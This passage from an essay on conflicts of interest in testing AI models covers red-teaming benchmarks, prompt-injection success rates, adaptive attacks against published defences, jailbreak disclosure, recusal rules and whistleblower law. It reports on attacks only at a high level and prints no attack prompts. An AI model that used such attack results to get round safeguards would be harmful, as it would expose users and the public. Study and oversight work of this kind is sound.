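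There is a good case for the arrangement, because a safety committee needs somebody who knows how models fail, and few such people have no commercial ties. In *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter*, an interview with the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, Kolter said that laboratories buy Gray Swan's testing, while other businesses are the main buyers of its protection. If so, he wouldn't gain from weakening OpenAI's models in order to sell OpenAI a filter. He might still gain indirectly, because a business whose chatbot runs on an easily hijacked model has more reason to buy Cygnal. However, *Not For Private Gain* (2026), which follows OpenAI's restructuring, reports that Kolter testified in court that the committee had delayed releases.

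Gray Swan's results also don't look rigged in OpenAI's favour. VentureBeat reports that in Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, 12.5% against Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 21.9% against OpenAI's GPT-5.1. This is only one benchmark, and Anthropic is a customer too. Similar results from a tester with no ties to any of the three companies would be more reassuring, particularly since Wing VC's *Investing in Gray Swan* claims that governments and laboratories use the team's benchmarks to decide whether a model is safe to deploy.

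Gray Swan could make its position much easier to check by logging when it found each serious attack, when it told every affected developer, and when it added the attack to a product. It would have to tell developers first, whether or not they are customers. An outside auditor could read the log and publish the typical delay without describing any attack. OpenAI could publish a list of the decisions Kolter stepped aside from. Gray Swan already promises in *Security* not to sue people who report flaws in its products in good faith, though it is unclear whether a prompt that gets past Cygnal counts as a flaw.

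### Grading one's own defence

Someone who builds a defence usually tests it against the attacks she had in mind when she built it, and it tends to pass. A real attacker changes approach after a refusal and tries again, so a fair test has to let the testers do the same. They should know how the defence works, choose their own methods and have enough time to adapt. In the October 2025 paper *The Attacker Moves Second*, researchers adapted their attacks to each of a dozen published defences and broke most of them, although the defences had looked strong in their creators' own tests.

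An attack's success rate can depend heavily on the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that when Shade attacked Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, it succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, 100 attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time, so some tasks were evidently much harder to attack than others. A developer could truthfully publish only the 4.7% figure and leave its customers badly misinformed. However, when the same model was operating a computer with extended thinking on, Shade still hadn't succeeded after 200 attempts.

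The length of a test matters for the same reason. Fredrikson told Kahn that in the first Arena contest, in 2024, the best-defended models withstood attacks for many hours, but skilled testers could usually break them within about a day. Those models would have passed an in-house test that stopped after an afternoon.

The researcher in the invented inventory may face this problem within months. If she writes a filter for her new employer, someone from another team should attack it, and that person's manager shouldn't be responsible for shipping it on time. She should hand over her design notes and a list of suspected weaknesses, since she knows best where the filter might fail.

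Developers face a similar conflict when they rate the severity of jailbreaks that outsiders report, because a high rating embarrasses a company that boasts about how well its model withstood testing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that developers often grade reports by rubrics that outsiders can't read, and that one developer may show little interest in a flaw that another rates as very severe. Despite its contacts, FAR.AI finds that laboratories dispute its severity ratings and decide alone how long a repair should take. In online discussions of OpenAI's biology bounty, people complained that participants who have signed the NDA have no recourse if OpenAI rejects their submissions.

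One argument for private grading is that the developer, unlike the researcher, can see whether its monitoring would have caught the attack and whether the answers were correct. A detailed public rubric for biological weapons might also show people which answers are useful. And a developer has to grade reports quickly, which a panel of outsiders probably couldn't do.

Under Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal, the developer would make the first decision. The developer would publish enough of its rubric for an expert to apply it, and a researcher who disagreed with a grade could appeal to an independent expert. The developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to count each such case in published totals. Suppose a developer rejects 40 reports in a year, researchers appeal 12, the expert sides with them on nine, and the leadership overrules the expert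 on six of those. The totals would show how often the leadership had overruled the expert without revealing anything about any jailbreak. Gleave's organisation could conceivably be paid to do this kind of grading, so the experts should be people who don't sell tests to the developer.

Outsiders currently have little influence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose expert panel grades developers' safety practices. In summer 2026 it gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, a grade defined partly by "little external input". Meta got a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-.

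On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to examine its models from inside the company. Apollo's team of six will work there for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

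In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. The criticism of the access seems fair, but the publication terms are still a good model for a smaller contract, because readers can see where the company withheld something.

### Testing a former employer, client or rival

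A researcher who tests a former client's model may know things about it that she promised to keep secret. She may also want the model to do well because she still has shares in the company, or want it to fail because she left on bad terms. When she tests a model made by a rival of her new employer, the employer can profit from any flaw she makes public. These interests can affect which attacks she tries, when she stops and how she words the result, even if every sentence in her report is true.

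Amazon had most of these interests at once when it reported the Fable 5 jailbreak that preceded the model's suspension. It has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, rents it computing power, sells access to its models and develops competing ones. As an investor, it loses money if Anthropic's value falls. As a cloud partner, it loses sales when a model goes offline, but customers may blame it if a dangerous model it sold harms them. As a competitor, it gains when customers have to look elsewhere. Amazon may therefore have acted against its financial interest, but nobody outside the company can work out how these interests balanced.

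A conflict of interest is a reason to check a report rather than reject it. In the Amazon case, Anthropic could check the report by running the exploit on other models. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* notes that the tip reportedly came from other technology companies as well as Amazon. That makes any private motive of Amazon's less important, although some of the other companies may have been competitors too.

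The people who check a report can have commitments of their own. Katie Moussouris, who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and found it unalarming, also joined more than 100 other security experts and executives in signing an open letter that called for the export controls to be lifted. She may have signed because of what she read, but readers should know about the letter when they weigh her opinion.

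Amazon can reasonably reply that a company should test what it sells to its own customers. Few organisations have the staff and computing power to test the most advanced models, and most of these have a stake in the result. Barring them would leave many flaws undiscovered. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google also worked with Anthropic on its severity scale, so companies with models to sell are helping to decide how everyone grades jailbreaks. They have useful experience, but someone with no model to sell should have an equal say.

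A company in Amazon's position could state its interests on the first page of its report and give the developer the same evidence it gives any official, and no later. It should also run the same attack on its own models and include the results. That last step is easy to check, and it would discourage a company from presenting a weakness that many models share as a competitor's failing.

### Recusal, waiting periods and disclosure of interests

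An individual researcher has three main ways to manage such a conflict, and she can combine them.

| Measure | When it suits | Main weakness | What others can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recusal: she takes no part in the work | A clear conflict with one company or project | The team loses her expertise | Whether her name appears on the decision or in the access logs |
| Waiting period: she stays out for a fixed time | Secrets that go out of date | An unfixed flaw doesn't expire with the calendar | The start and end dates |
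| Disclosure: she does the work and declares the interest | Minor or unavoidable interests | Readers may not know how much to discount the result | Whether the declaration is complete |

Recusal works best when the conflict rarely comes up. Bret Taylor chairs OpenAI's board and also runs Sierra, which makes customer-service chatbots. In 2024 he promised to recuse himself whenever the two might overlap. He told Fortune (2024) that Sierra didn't compete directly with OpenAI and was one of its customers, although a customer also has an interest in OpenAI's decisions. The investor Reid Hoffman had left the board the year before to avoid the appearance of a conflict with other AI companies he was involved with. A resignation is easier to check than a recusal, but a board that lost everyone with outside interests would have few experts left.

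Paul Christiano's recusal is much broader. In September 2026, while he was a senior technical adviser at CAISI, he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The foundation's announcement states that in his government role he will stay out of all OpenAI matters and all evaluations of models. The recusal has to cover other companies' models because a harsh evaluation of a competitor could help OpenAI as much as a lenient one of its own model. But Christiano had been evaluating advanced models at CAISI, so the government loses much of the work he was there to do. Because the foundation published the terms, anyone can object if he later takes part in an evaluation. Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, quotes Christiano as wanting people to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results",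 and a published recusal fits that standard fairly well.

Waiting periods are common in government. Under US federal ethics rules, officials generally must stay out of specific matters involving an employer they left within the past year, unless their agency decides that the benefits of their participation outweigh the concern about their impartiality. A year is probably long enough for product plans and team gossip to go stale, but not for a jailbreak that the former client never fixed. For a red teamer, the period should end after a year or when the former client confirms that it has fixed the flaws she knows about, whichever is later. If the client never answers, her manager and a lawyer can review the restriction each year. The restriction should limit which systems she tests, not whether she can take the job. Her NDA still applies after the restriction ends.

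Disclosure alone is enough when a tester evaluates the models of a rival company she has never worked for. Everyone at her own company has the same interest in the result, so giving the work to a colleague would not remove the conflict. Her report can name her employer and give the number of attempts and the exact version of each model, and she can let an outside tester repeat a sample of the attacks.

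### When an employer leaves a serious flaw open

An employee who finds that her employer has left a dangerous flaw unfixed can feel pressure to keep quiet even if nobody asks her to. Her salary and shares depend on the company, the people who would have to delay the release are her friends, and she may reasonably hope that somebody more senior is already dealing with it.

David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI, left after more than three years and criticised the company in The Atlantic. He argued that it fixes safety problems only after they appear, citing the attack on Hugging Face and an emergency stop that failed to halt an AI agent. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, he thought that he should have stayed and fought for change, but that the company's pace made this nearly impossible. He could criticise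 the company's culture in public without teaching anyone an attack, but an employee who knows about an unfixed jailbreak has to be far more careful about what they disclose.

She should also consider that her employer may be right. A rushed filter can block legitimate medical or security work, and management may have reduced the risk in ways she can't see, such as by monitoring suspicious accounts. Keeping the problem internal also avoids alerting attackers. So she needs to find out whether the company has weighed the danger and disagreed with her, or is ignoring it.

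For a jailbreak that gives real help with biological weapons, she could proceed in this order:

1. **Team.** She writes to whoever is responsible for the safeguard, describes the evidence and asks for a decision within two or three days.
2. **Management.** If she gets no satisfactory answer, she goes to the head of safety or security, preferably someone who doesn't also set the release date. She asks for the decision and the reasons in writing.
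3. **Board.** She takes the written record to the committee responsible for safety, through an anonymous channel if she needs one.
4. **Regulator.** She tells a public authority with technical staff what the flaw allows, who knows about it and what the company has refused to do. She should see a lawyer first if there is time.
5. **Public.** If the authority doesn't act and people remain in danger, she says that a serious flaw exists and that the company hasn't fixed it. She never publishes the prompt.

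A minor flaw might justify months between these steps. If people are in immediate danger, or the next person on the list is the one hiding the flaw, she should skip ahead.

Going to the board works only if the board can find out what is happening. Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI director, testified that the old board was not confident it was properly informed, according to Courthouse News. Encouragingly, the present committee has used its power to delay releases, but it still depends largely on what employees tell it. A written report from someone who tested the model could be more useful to the committee than another management presentation.

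### Whistleblower protection in California and the EU

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and the EU's whistleblower directive of 2019 both protect some people who take these steps.

| | SB 53 | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees of advanced-model developers whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers, former workers, job applicants, freelancers and contractors' staff |
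| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's transparency rules | Breaches of EU law in listed areas; the AI Act adds its own rules |
| To whom | California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate | The organisation's own channel or a public authority, in either order |
| Going public | No specific protection | Protection under conditions, such as an imminent danger to the public or a failure to act on an earlier report |

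SB 53 bars developers from retaliating over these reports or using contracts to prevent them. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give the person who made the report monthly updates, and normally share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. A quarter is a long time to wait if a jailbreak helps people make weapons, so an urgent report should go directly to the board.

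SB 53 sets a high threshold for danger. To count as catastrophic, a risk must involve a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Expert-level help with biological weapons can count, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so a jailbreak that helps a human hacker probably doesn't qualify. An employee could still report it if the developer had broken its own published safety framework or misled the public about a catastrophic risk, since either could breach the transparency rules. The law doesn't protect freelance testers, though they often find the flaws.

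The EU directive is better for freelancers. It requires organisations with at least 50 workers to have an internal channel, which must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. A contract can't take away the rights the directive grants. But people who report need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and concerns a breach, and an unfixed jailbreak isn't automatically a breach. Their case would be stronger for a very capable model, because the AI Act requires providers of such models to assess and reduce systemic risks. National laws also apply the directive differently.

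Even with legal protection, an employee who reports a safety problem may lose her job, wait years for a court to award her compensation, and find that other employers quietly avoid her. The US trade-secret immunity covers only some of these reports. Employers can reduce the risk by extending the same protection to freelancers in their contracts. They can also publish how many safety reports they received, how many reached the board and how long each took to resolve. A large company that reported none for a whole year would need to explain why.

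### A model declaration of interests

If a researcher declares her conflicts before her first assignment, she won't have to explain them later, when the explanation may look like an excuse. The declaration shouldn't break the promises it describes. If an NDA forbids her from even naming a client, she can tell her new employer which systems she must avoid without saying why, and leave the name with her own lawyer. The example below is for the invented researcher on her first day, and she should update it whenever an entry changes.

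| Subject | Declaration on 16 November 2026 | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Previous work | Three years of freelance testing; names of clients who permit it; the rest withheld under NDAs | The named clients |
| Money | Share options in the new employer; no shares in other AI developers; a possible bounty payment from developer A | The employer's lawyers, from contracts and account statements |
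| Attacks and products | One jailbreak affecting several developers, reported on 4 November; no income from any product that defends against it | The developers that received the report |
| Open disclosures | Two, which she will finish privately with the employer's written permission | The coordinator or the software's maintainers |
| Continuing promises | Confidentiality towards former clients; an NDA with developer A that has no end date | Her lawyer, from the contracts |
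| Recusal | No testing of former clients' or developer A's systems, no grading of her own reports, no sole testing of her own filters | The employer's access logs and sign-off records |
| End of recusal from testing | 16 November 2027, or when the company concerned confirms that it has fixed the flaws she knows about, if later | Her manager and the company concerned |
| Raising concerns | She may go to the safety committee or a public authority without her manager's permission | Anyone who reads her employment contract |
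| Next review | 3 February 2027, the day after she plans to publish her general description | Her manager |
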